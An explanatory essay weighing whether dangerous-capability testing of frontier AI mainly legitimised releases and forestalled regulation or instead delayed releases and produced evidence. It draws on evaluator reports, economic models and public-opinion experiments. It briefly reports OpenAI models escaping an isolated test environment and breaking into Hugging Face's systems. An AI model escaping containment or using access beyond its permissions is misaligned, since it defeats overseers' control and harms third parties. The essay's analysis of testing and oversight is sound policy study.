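# Did Dangerous Capability Testing Mainly Reassure Regulators and Ease Frontier AI Releases?

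## The two accounts and the testing they dispute

Dangerous capability testing measures whether an AI model can do things that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. It applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies, independent organisations and government institutes in Britain and the United States have run such tests, often in the last weeks before a model goes on sale.

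People who worry about the same dangers disagree over what capability testing has accomplished. Critics say its main effect was to make releases look acceptable and to give governments a reason not to adopt stricter rules. Defenders say it delayed or changed releases and produced evidence that nobody outside the companies would otherwise have had. Companies and legislators might also have done much the same without any tests.

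### What the tests measure, and who runs them

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a capability test as measuring how much closer a model moves a particular actor towards a specified harmful outcome, compared with the tools that actor already has. Even a model skilled at explaining uranium enrichment does little for a novice who has no centrifuges, though it might help a state with a civilian nuclear industry.

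Testers ask the model expert-level questions, give it hacking or research tasks on a computer, or run trials comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only the internet. The method can change the result. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-step work. Someone could therefore cite the protocol study to raise alarm or the laboratory trial to reassure a legislator.

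Results also depend on elicitation, the tester's effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it poor tools and too little time. A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one. Apollo Research concedes in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that behavioural tests can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, never that it is absent.

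Developers do most of the testing themselves and report the results in a system card, the document a company publishes alongside a new model. Outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, also test developers' models. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do unaided and whether their developers could lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Apollo Research, another evaluator, focuses on deception by AI systems.

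The British and American governments each run a testing body. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

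### From a test result to a release

A developer's frontier safety policy, a set of published rules linking test results to safeguards or to limits on training and release, largely determines what happens after a test. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), describes such policies as a way for companies to set conditional red lines.

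Typically, a company works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. It tests the model, usually during training and again before release, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds protections against misuse, such as filters on dangerous requests, and tightens security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy. It then decides whether those measures are enough to release the model.

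Under OpenAI's rules, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even while developing the model.

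METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve policies. All twelve include safeguards at deployment, but only nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Seven include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. A quarter of the policies therefore have no stated conditions under which a worrying result would halt a release. In the rest, the company normally interprets the result and decides what to do.

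### 2023 to late 2026

In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, ran the first outside tests, examining OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. The first frontier safety policy followed in September. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments and leading companies endorsed joint testing of the next generation of models, and Britain and the United States each announced a testing institute. According to METR, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety policies, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025.

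Testing became a more public matter in 2026. President Trump's executive order of June 2 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would let developers give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. In July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The White House finalised its voluntary tests of hacking ability by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI had lost two directors within months and stopped publishing its assessments. By October it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,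 which appears in government guidance described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On November 10, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to make government review compulsory before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that one of them, Josh Gottheimer, argued a week later that voluntary testing could not replace such oversight.

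### The reassurance account

According to the reassurance account, testing's main counterfactual effect was to legitimise releases and forestall stronger regulation. A counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the testing. Testing forestalls regulation if it makes stricter rules less likely to pass, whether or not anyone intends it.

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns over the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, made the fullest case for this account in 2026. The underlying complaint is close to that of Alfour (2026), who originated ControlAI's plan for approaching institutions directly. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* argues that most lay people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, while most AI policy organisations act as if the main obstacle were persuading people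 and so care a great deal about respectability.

The case against testing begins with the lack of rules requiring anyone to act on a bad result, without which a test protects no one. Apollo Research itself lists, among the assumptions behind its work, that regulations will require independent audits and action when a result is worrying. The ControlAI adviser replies that no such regulations exist, that no company has ever had to hold back a model because of an outside test, and that testing draws money and talent away from the effort to pass the laws it depends on. By 2026 it was too strong to say that no rules existed, since the European Union's code of practice and a Californian law both refer to capability thresholds. But neither gives an outside evaluator the power to stop a release, which is the central issue in the dispute.

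The adviser next argues that the burden of proof should fall on the company, which should have to show that its research will not kill everyone before continuing it, because leading researchers warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction and still disagree about how likely this is and what would make a system safe. Under capability testing, by contrast, development and release go ahead unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. This default matters more because tests cannot prove that a capability is absent. If the tests are weak or the tester runs out of time, the result is "no danger found" and the model ships.

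Finally, the adviser argues that evaluators are not independent. Companies decide whether and when outsiders get access to a model, and people move between the companies, the evaluators and the government institutes. The adviser thinks this produces a shared outlook, and that legislators take the evaluators' silence about extinction as neutral confirmation that nothing is urgent.

An evaluator who truthfully tells a busy legislator that the latest model cannot yet help with a pandemic weapon may leave that legislator calmer than the overall trend warrants. People who work on audits share some of this worry. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker warns of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence".

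The ControlAI adviser's argument is narrower than the full reassurance account because it covers only outside evaluators and UK AISI, while developers run most capability tests themselves. Even if METR or Apollo Research should have spent its money on campaigning, that would not show what effect OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal testing had.

### The friction account

According to the friction account, the main effect of testing, compared with no testing, was to delay, restrict or change releases and to create evidence that others could use. Evaluators described how this should work before testing had much of a track record. Apollo Research expected audits to catch some dangerous systems before deployment and to give safety research more time by delaying others. Companies may also take more care during training if they know an audit is coming and that failing it will lose them money or harm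 their reputation. A demonstration that a model can hack at a superhuman level, for instance, might convince officials and the public that AI needs regulation.

METR puts more weight on evidence than on delay. It argues that the world needs early warnings, and independent institutions able to analyse them, because decision-makers may not see a danger coming or may have too little time to respond once it is obvious. On this view, testing could be valuable even if it changes no release for years. Political will might rise suddenly after an accident, and a government that already had methods and trained testers could make a better informed response.

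Defenders also answer the objection about missing rules by arguing that voluntary testing makes rules easier to pass. Legislators find it hard to pass a requirement that nobody knows how to carry out, but if working tests and competent testers already exist, a law needs only to make the voluntary practice compulsory. Defenders say evaluators were developing the tests and expertise first, and several laws passed since then make some use of them. As for the overlap in staff, they answer that the field is small and that financial regulators also recruit from the industry they oversee.

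Apollo Research's paper supports parts of both accounts. It lists safety-washing, in which developers use audits "as fig leaves for the risks", as one way auditing could do net harm, and says that if recommendations lead to no safety improvements "there is not much point in doing audits". But it also lists as benefits that effective audits would make AI a less risky investment and increase public trust in it. Apollo treats reassurance as a benefit, provided the audits are effective. Both sides can therefore agree that testing reassures, and much of their dispute is about whether the reassurance was warranted.

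Not all evaluators claim that testing before release is enough. METR's January 2025 note, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argues that such testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. A model can do harm before any customer sees it if its developer uses it internally or a thief steals it.

### Who has to prove what

Defenders respond to the objection about the burden of proof by saying that testing did not move the burden onto the public, because the public already bore it. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, an activity is generally lawful until a legislature restricts it, and whoever wants the restriction has to persuade the legislature, with test results as one possible source of evidence.

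Defenders of capability testing cite American drug regulation as a precedent. In the nineteenth century, sellers of medicines had to prove almost nothing. Congress began in 1906 with a law aimed mainly at adulterated and mislabelled products. In 1938 it required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it added proof that the drug worked. The burden of proof passed to manufacturers over more than half a century, helped by public outrage at particular disasters and by the agencies that earlier laws had created. Defenders see capability testing as an attempt to lay the same groundwork faster.

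The comparison also partly supports the critics, because the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 built on earlier legislation that bound every seller, whereas a company can decline a voluntary test. Deadlines can also shift the burden back to the government. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale if the government did not object within a set period, a default that Congress removed in 1962. The bill of November 2026 contains a similar default. MeriTalk notes that a developer could deploy its model if the government failed to finish the review on time.

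### The no-effect account, and four claims to keep apart

On the no-effect account, releases and laws would have been much the same without testing. Competition might set release dates, companies might add misuse filters anyway to protect their reputation, and legislators might respond to lobbying, elections and accidents. Few people defend this as a complete position, but doubts about the quality of the tests lend it some support. *twitter thread on ai safety evals* expresses concern that much of the work follows the logic that something must be done and this is something, and says that attempts to predict a model's economic or scientific impact from tests of the model alone will often give worthless results. Poor tests can still reassure people, so this doubt does not by itself favour the no-effect account over the reassurance account.

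The ControlAI adviser's own argument partly supports this view. If no outside test ever constrained a company, removing those tests would seemingly not have changed releases. The reassurance account's case for harm therefore depends on a further claim that, without the tests, either releases would have met more resistance or stricter rules would have passed.

The dispute therefore contains four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others:

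1. Releases were easier because of testing: customers, investors or officials accepted models that they would otherwise have resisted.
2. Testing forestalled rules that legislatures or agencies would otherwise have adopted.
3. Testing slowed releases or changed them, for example by limiting who could use a model or by adding safeguards.
4. Testing put evidence in the hands of people outside the company, who could then act on it.

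In the reassurance account, testing made releases easier and forestalled rules, while in the friction account it changed releases and produced shared evidence. All four claims can be true at once. For example, a company might delay a model for a month because of a test result and then publish a system card that a legislator cites as a reason to wait, while a government institute learns from the same tests how fast models' hacking skills are improving. Whether testing "mainly" reassured regulators and eased releases therefore depends on the relative size of these effects, which have no common unit. It is hard to compare a month's delay to one model with a law that never passed without some view of how much harm each would have prevented.

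The comparison should also be with a world in which, from 2023 onwards, nobody inside or outside the companies tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and everyone is free to respond to that absence. Companies might have made some other voluntary promise. Campaigners might have spent their money and staff time lobbying for a ban instead, with or without success. Legislators might have acted sooner out of ignorance, or found no specific danger to legislate about. Companies would still have measured how well their models write code and answer science questions, because customers pay for those abilities, and this would have revealed some signs of danger. The effect of testing is the difference between that world and the actual one, and it could be a good deal smaller than the visible activity around the tests suggests.

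## What theory says a safety test does to a regulator

A simple case with one regulator, one test and one decision makes the comparison with a world without testing easier to follow. Suppose the regulator thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and will accept at most 10%. The test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test flags 120 of the dangerous models and 40 of the safe ones, so 160 models fail and 840 pass. The share of dangerous models is 9.5% among those that pass (80 of 840) and 75% among those that fail (120 of 160).

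A pass therefore lowers the regulator's estimate from 20% to 9.5%, just inside its limit, and a fail raises it to 75%. Weighted by how often each result happens, the two estimates average exactly 20%. The average equals the starting estimate for any test and any starting estimate. A regulator that reasons correctly can't expect a test to lower its estimate on average, because it should already have lowered the estimate. If a test usually lowers the estimate a little, it must occasionally raise it a lot. A test that passes everything leaves the estimate at 20%.

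So a regulator who understands the test is not reassured on average, even though 84% of the results are passes.

### Why the default matters

The regulator's decisions can still change a great deal. Suppose the law bars a model's release until the regulator approves it. Without a test, the regulator puts the risk at 20%, above its limit, and approves nothing. With the test, it approves the 840 models that pass, including 80 dangerous ones. Under this default, testing can add releases but can't prevent any.

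Now suppose that companies may release a model by default, and the regulator can stop them only if the model fails the test. Testing can then only stop releases. Without the test, all 1,000 models go on sale, including 200 dangerous ones. With it, the regulator stops 120 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, and the same 840 models go on sale as in the previous case.

The two cases have the same test and the same models on the market, but they differ in what would have happened without testing. As a result, testing let 80 dangerous models onto the market in one case and kept 120 off it in the other.

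Frontier AI has been much closer to the permissive case, since release normally goes ahead unless somebody objects. That seems to favour the friction account, but only if a government or the company itself will act on a failed test. If neither will, all 1,000 models go on sale with or without the test, as the no-effect account predicts.

The default also determines whether a company gains from being tested. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out when someone can benefit from designing an investigation even though the audience knows their motives. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both think there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, so without more evidence the judge acquits. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full outcome honestly.

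A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. The investigation changes her decisions even though her average estimate of the chance of guilt stays at 30%.

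The same calculation applies to a developer when the law bars release by default. With a perfect test, the regulator would approve only the 80% of models that are safe. The developer would prefer a test that never flags a safe model and catches only five in nine of the dangerous ones. A model that passed would then have exactly a 10% chance of being dangerous, the most the regulator accepts, and about 89% of models would pass. The developer would not want a weaker test, because a pass would no longer satisfy the regulator. A regulator who understands the test therefore forces it to meet some minimum quality, though the developer captures most of the benefit.

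Under a permissive default, the regulator already allows the release, so the developer can gain nothing from the regulator by testing. If the regulator can act on failures, an honest test of the original kind creates a 16% chance that the developer loses the release.

Developers nevertheless test voluntarily. They may want to know what they have built. They may also have customers, such as banks, that would refuse to buy an untested model, so a test can help sales even though it can only cause trouble with the regulator. Finally, developers may expect the permissive default to end and hope that testing will preserve it. This last motive is the most relevant to forestalling regulation, but it is not possible to tell from voluntary testing alone what motivates a developer.

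Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the person choosing the investigation starts with the same information as the audience and cannot conceal or distort the outcome. Both assumptions are generous to AI companies, which usually know something about a model before arranging a formal test and often write the report themselves.

### What the reassurance account needs

The high share of passes is therefore not enough to establish the reassurance account, which must also explain why passes would change decisions in the companies' favour.

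Passing safety tests may have prevented stricter rules. A legislature that put the risk at 20% would have barred release, but it lowered its estimate to 10% after the models passed and allowed release. No one has to make a mistake for this to happen. Critics could still object if they thought a 10% risk was far too high, which is likely if "dangerous" means capable of causing mass deaths.

Alternatively, observers may trust tests too much. Suppose the regulator believes that a test catches 90% of dangerous models when it really catches 30%, and correctly believes that it flags 5% of safe models. After a pass, the regulator puts the risk at 2.6%, but the true risk is 15.6%, well above the limit. Averaged over passes and failures, the regulator's estimate falls from 20% to 10.5%, although the models are as dangerous as before.

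Selective reporting can also mislead a regulator. Suppose the company can run the original test up to three times and report only a single pass. If the attempts are independent, 78.4% of dangerous models will pass at least once, as will practically all safe ones. The probability that a model with a reported pass is dangerous is then 16.4%, but a regulator who thinks the company tested once will still infer 9.5%.

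This example assumes independent runs, which makes it more extreme than most real cases, since repeated runs on one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Retesting is not suspect in itself. If a model must pass all three runs, the risk after three passes falls to 1.8%, though the test now flags 14% of safe models. The regulator needs to know how many runs there were and how the company combined them, which published reports may not disclose.

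A company could instead test once, publish passes and say nothing about failures. A regulator who knew this would treat silence as a failure and lose no information. A regulator who ignored the silence would keep its 20% estimate for the unreported models and lower it to 9.5% for those with published passes. Its average estimate would fall to 11.2%.

| Testing arrangement | Share of models with a reported pass | Risk the regulator infers from a pass | True risk after a pass | Regulator's average estimate |
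|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One test, correctly understood | 84% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 20% |
| Regulator believes detection is 90%; it is 30% | 90% | 2.6% | 15.6% | 10.5% |
| Three tries, one pass enough; regulator assumes one try | 96% | 9.5% | 16.4% | 12.4% |
| Failures unpublished; regulator ignores silence | 84% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 11.2% |

In the last three arrangements, the regulator is, on average, less worried than the evidence warrants. A regulator who underrates a good test will instead stay too worried after a pass. Supporting the reassurance account therefore requires evidence that officials overrate tests or see a favorable selection of them, not just that tests are imperfect.

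### How often tests miss a dangerous model

The example treats the detection rate as known and fixed. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) formally model a detection rate that varies with the level of danger. They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their illustrations, and assign the tests a sensitivity at each point. They assume that tests can miss a danger but never give a false positive. Testers take the highest level they detect as their estimate, so the estimate is a lower bound on the AI system's danger.

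The chance that a test misses a capability threshold the model has crossed is e^(−R), where R is the test's sensitivity added up over every level between the threshold and the model's actual level. If sensitivity is 0.5 per unit and the model is five units past the threshold, R is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is about 8%. If sensitivity is 0.1 per unit over the same distance, the chance is about 61%.

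Tests therefore have to work beyond the threshold as well as up to it. In one illustration by Bova and colleagues, the threshold is at level 5 and the tests have low but constant sensitivity. The chance of never detecting the crossing, even as models reach the top of the scale, is just under 10%. If sensitivity drops sharply past level 6, perhaps because evaluators lacked the money to develop harder tests, the chance rises to about 40%. When the threshold itself lies beyond the drop, the chance exceeds 80%, and four times the sensitivity at lower levels no longer helps.

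If testers concentrate all their effort on high levels of danger, they may eventually detect when models reach them, but they will have seen little of the rise beforehand, and a government may have no response ready. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited testing budget between severe dangers and those close to what current models can already do.

They expect competition to make detection worse over time. Companies might fund testing well at first, then cut the funding as the rewards for an early release grow. Early tests keep estimates of danger fairly accurate until models become more dangerous than the tests can detect, and then the estimates fall far behind. An official who judged the tests by their early record could trust them most just before they stopped working. A lack of alarming results near a threshold might also lead people to spend less on testing or speed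 up development.

Even when a test finds a danger, the company may not act on it. Bova and colleagues describe how staff facing a deadline could dismiss the first warning as a false positive, then design new tests to justify dismissing it. Companies could also report the risk only after adding safeguards, and continue training because the reported risk is low, even though it depends on safeguards that haven't been tried for long. In the regulator example, both practices would make a failed test count as a pass.

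The percentages in these illustrations come from sensitivities that Bova and colleagues chose, so they do not estimate the quality of any actual test. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer real sensitivities from the results published by Apollo Research and METR. They also acknowledge that real tests can produce false positives, which their model rules out. This omission matters because the possibility of a false positive makes it plausible to dismiss a warning.

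Regulators are therefore unlikely to know whether a test catches 30%, 60% or 90% of dangerous models, but they can allow for that uncertainty. A regulator who thinks 30% and 90% equally likely should treat a single test as if it caught 60%, and put the chance that a passing model is dangerous at 9.5%. Regulators trust a pass too much when they act as though they know the test catches 90%.

### Restraint as a way to avoid rules

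In the models so far, a company influences the government only by supplying information. Economists have also studied firms that restrain themselves to avoid regulation.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that an industry can discourage citizens from campaigning for a rule by voluntarily giving them part of what they want. Citizens who would benefit from the rule have to organise, follow the issue and press legislators to act, and they are less likely to make that effort when they have less to gain from it.

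Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict pollution law would be worth 10 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 4, leaving a net gain of 6. If the industry voluntarily makes cuts worth 6 to them, the law would add only another 4, which is no more than the cost of campaigning, so they have no reason to campaign. If campaigning cost 8, cuts worth 2 would be enough. The easier it is for citizens to organise, the larger the voluntary cuts needed to prevent a campaign.

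Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads firms to restrain themselves, using data on toxic chemical releases in the United States. They treated growing membership of conservation groups as a sign of a stronger threat, and found that the stronger threat led firms to reduce their releases. The reductions were real, even though firms had a political reason to make them. This suggests that an AI company's wish to avoid regulation does not show that its testing lacks substance.

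The welfare result from Maxwell and colleagues also gives critics of voluntary measures less support than they might expect, because self-regulation can keep a rule from passing without leaving the public worse off. Citizens give up a campaign only if the voluntary cuts leave them at least as well off as campaigning would have, and firms make the cuts only if doing so costs less than facing the law. Under some conditions, self-regulation therefore makes some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of political influence are counted.

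This conclusion depends on citizens knowing what the restraint is worth. Suppose they value a testing programme at 6 when its protection is worth only 1. They drop a campaign that would have given them a net gain of 6, which leaves them 5 worse off. This is the same mistake as overestimating a test's detection rate, but it affects a law rather than a single release.

Cutting pollution reduces harm directly, whereas a company that tests a model and releases it whatever the result has shown no restraint, though observers might think it has. A promise to withhold models that fail is much closer to what Maxwell and colleagues had in mind, provided the company keeps it.

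In this model, the defenders' claim that voluntary testing makes rules easier to pass means that testing lowers the cost of campaigning. In the invented example, if testing cuts that cost from 4 to 1, the industry has to offer restraint worth 9 rather than 6 to keep citizens from campaigning. Voluntary testing could then both weaken the case for a law and make the law easier to obtain. The model cannot determine which effect is larger.

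Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, study a similar contest over time, in which activists can boycott a firm and a regulator can impose a rule. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A regulator who would prefer the firm to act voluntarily has a reason to wait, and so does a firm that hopes nobody will force it to act. Delay may do more harm in AI than in many older industries, since models can improve a great deal while everybody waits.

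Whether activists or firms gain from activism and self-regulation depends on how active the regulator is. If the regulator is inactive, firms restrain themselves to avoid or end boycotts, which benefits activists and harms firms. If the regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to prevent public rules, which benefits firms and harms activists. The ControlAI adviser's complaint fits only the second case. If governments were not ready to act on frontier AI between 2023 and 2026, the same theory suggests that campaigners gained from whatever restraint they could get.

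These models show that forestalling regulation is possible, but they don't show that it happened. The most direct support comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which found in experiments on environmental rules that modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for stricter regulation.

### Rivals, attention and the quality of the rule

The invented pollution example treats an industry as one firm. If several AI companies had to offer restraint worth 6 between them, each would prefer the others to provide it, and one refusal might bring on the law they all hoped to avoid. Rivals also complicate the regulator example, because when a failed test keeps one company's model off the market, customers may turn to a competitor's model that is just as dangerous and less thoroughly tested. Counting the 120 dangerous models that the regulator stopped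 would then overstate the harm that testing prevented.

Legislators also have little time for the calculations above. If they take up AI only when something alarming happens, they will ignore the 840 passes and notice some of the 160 failures. Testing would then make stricter rules more likely, even though most results are reassuring. But a legislature may have time for only one AI bill per session. If a bill requiring tests takes the place of one requiring companies to prove safety, testing has forestalled the stricter rule without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

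The regulator in the example judges one finished model, but a legislator has to set rules for models that do not yet exist. Even with better tests of current models, a legislator could still take a passed test as good news about the overall trend.

Finally, forestalling a rule harms the public only if the rule would have helped. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both. In this model, a weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no minimum, because the general-purpose company can reduce its own safety work and leave the specialist to reach the required level. The public may therefore have been better off if testing forestalled a rule of that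 kind, but losing a strict rule for the companies that build frontier models could have been serious.

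## Experiments on whether voluntary restraint weakens demand for rules

Researchers have tested whether people want less regulation once they hear that companies are restraining themselves, in experiments on plastic packaging, insecticides and other environmental problems. No similar experiment on AI safety tests has turned up, though one may exist, so for now the argument about AI has to rely on these older cases.

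### When a whole industry joins in

Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. The bird conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists, and their study of officials was a pilot for a survey panel called CivicPulse.

Malhotra (2019) describes the procedure in a short account for general readers. Participants first said how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about ways companies might restrain themselves, and said again how strongly they supported the rule. The voluntary programmes varied in depth (containers with 70% or 30% recycled content) and breadth (covering every company or only half the industry).

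Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, most strongly when every company joined. In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported the effect only when nearly all companies in an industry took part.

They also simulated how the contest over a rule might turn out. With no voluntary programme, the side favouring regulation dominated in 68% of cases. A broad and deep programme cut this to 4%, and a broad but shallow one to 16%. The shallow programme therefore achieved about four-fifths of the deep one's reduction. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment, may be effective.

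This is the most useful finding in the literature for critics of capability testing. Nearly all the leading American AI developers now take part in some form of testing, several of them under voluntary agreements with CAISI. But the commitments behind the tests differ considerably, and not every safety policy has conditions for halting a release. A legislator who counts the participants without reading the policies will think the whole industry is acting together.

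The percentages call for some caution because they describe simulated outcomes, not actual laws that failed. When two sides are closely matched, a small shift in opinion can change the winner in most runs, so a fall from 68% to 16% doesn't necessarily mean a large shift in opinion. Participants who are asked the same question twice may also guess that the text in between was meant to change their answer.

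### Why the effect may shrink or reverse

Voluntary action can also draw attention to a problem. If a supermarket announces that it will sell only cage-free eggs, some shoppers may conclude that hens need legal protection. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, mention an earlier study in which commitments by individual firms moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for corporate efforts of this kind.)

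Kim and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments of their own, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the American population. In one, they told a randomly chosen group about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste and told the others nothing, then asked about a law that would make customers pay a refundable deposit on bottles. Some people also heard that Coca-Cola supported the law, some heard that it opposed the law, and some heard neither. The pledges made the company look more moral and credible, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the law and did not make Coca-Cola meaningfully better at persuading people for or against it.

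The other experiment used conditions that favored a change in opinion. It concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this issue, and few people have fixed views on it. Participants read about Walmart's voluntary efforts, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and everyone also read arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when Kim and colleagues compared separate groups, and by about 5 when they compared the same people's answers.

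Kim and colleagues also repeated the industry-wide version, because a study of one company's efforts is not a fair test of a claim about whole industries. They found no effect across the full sample. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant drop.

The number of companies taking part partly explains why these findings differ. When only one company makes a promise, its competitors can carry on as before, and the promise shows that the new practice is affordable, which is an argument for requiring it of everyone. If the whole industry has already adopted the practice, a law seems less necessary. But the weak replication also used the whole-industry condition, so the number of companies can't be the full explanation. People may also have grown used to corporate pledges and already assume that companies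 are doing something, so they learn little from reading about another programme.

Kim and colleagues propose that voluntary efforts can change beliefs about how credible the firm is, whether a law is needed, whether a law is feasible, and how serious the problem is. In the Walmart experiment, people who read about the company's efforts thought it less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support for a law. They also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support. The two roughly offset each other. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment randomised what people read, not what they believed.

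All four beliefs have a counterpart in AI. News that a developer hires virologists to test its models may make the company seem responsible and a law seem unnecessary. People may also learn from it, for the first time, that a chatbot could help someone make a virus and that testing for this is possible. Defenders who say voluntary testing makes rules easier to pass rely on the belief that such testing is feasible.

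### Voters, activists and officials

The reassurance account is mostly about people in government, but Kim and colleagues studied ordinary Americans. They say their results reveal little about whether voluntary efforts make firms more credible when they lobby regulators directly, or whether such efforts persuade campaigners to press companies instead of legislators. The evidence on officials and activists therefore still comes from Malhotra and colleagues. The near-null replication with the public doesn't overturn those findings, but it raises some doubt about how well they would replicate.

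Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people do in politics. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) measured donations as well as voting intentions in an experiment held shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. Giving people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund did not reduce their donations to the political cause or their intention to vote for the law. If anything, support rose modestly, and a British replication gave similar results. However, the participants were acting themselves rather than hearing about restraint by an industry, so the experiment is better evidence on whether doing some good makes people feel they have done enough than on whether they trust companies to do it for them.

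### What people want from AI regulation

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between kinds of AI rules. Their study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is the largest relevant experiment on AI. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

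Participants then chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals aimed at safety than those aimed at innovation. Their preference for government over company proposals was only about a quarter as large. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government proposals, Brazilians slightly preferred those from firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

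After more than two years of capability testing, the public still wanted rules, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether demand would have been greater without the tests. The mild preference for government-written rules is a bigger problem for defenders of testing than the headline figure, because people who care a lot about safety but less about who writes the rules might accept a convincing programme run by the companies. But even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when participants rated them separately, so accepting company rules may not mean rejecting government ones.

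American policy is also far from what Americans told the survey they wanted. Of the approaches they compared, Lundgren and Tallberg describe the American one, which emphasizes innovation and the market, as the least consistent with public preferences. If strong public support for regulation has not led to much of it, a shift of 2 or 3 points in that support probably wouldn't determine whether a bill passes. Any large effect of testing on legislation would more likely come from its influence on officials, their advisers and the groups that lobby them.

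*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessments, and even to direct government testing. This suggests that a result from METR might reassure people more than the same result from OpenAI. But people who prefer independent testers may also want a law requiring independent testing.

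### Does reassurance about a company carry over to the law?

A safety test could improve a company's image without reducing interest in regulation, as Coca-Cola's pledges did. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in survey data on AI that trust in AI companies was no longer significantly related to support for stronger regulation once the analysis accounted for how risky people thought AI was. Lundgren and Tallberg also accounted for perceived risk and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, while people who saw more risk wanted more regulation.

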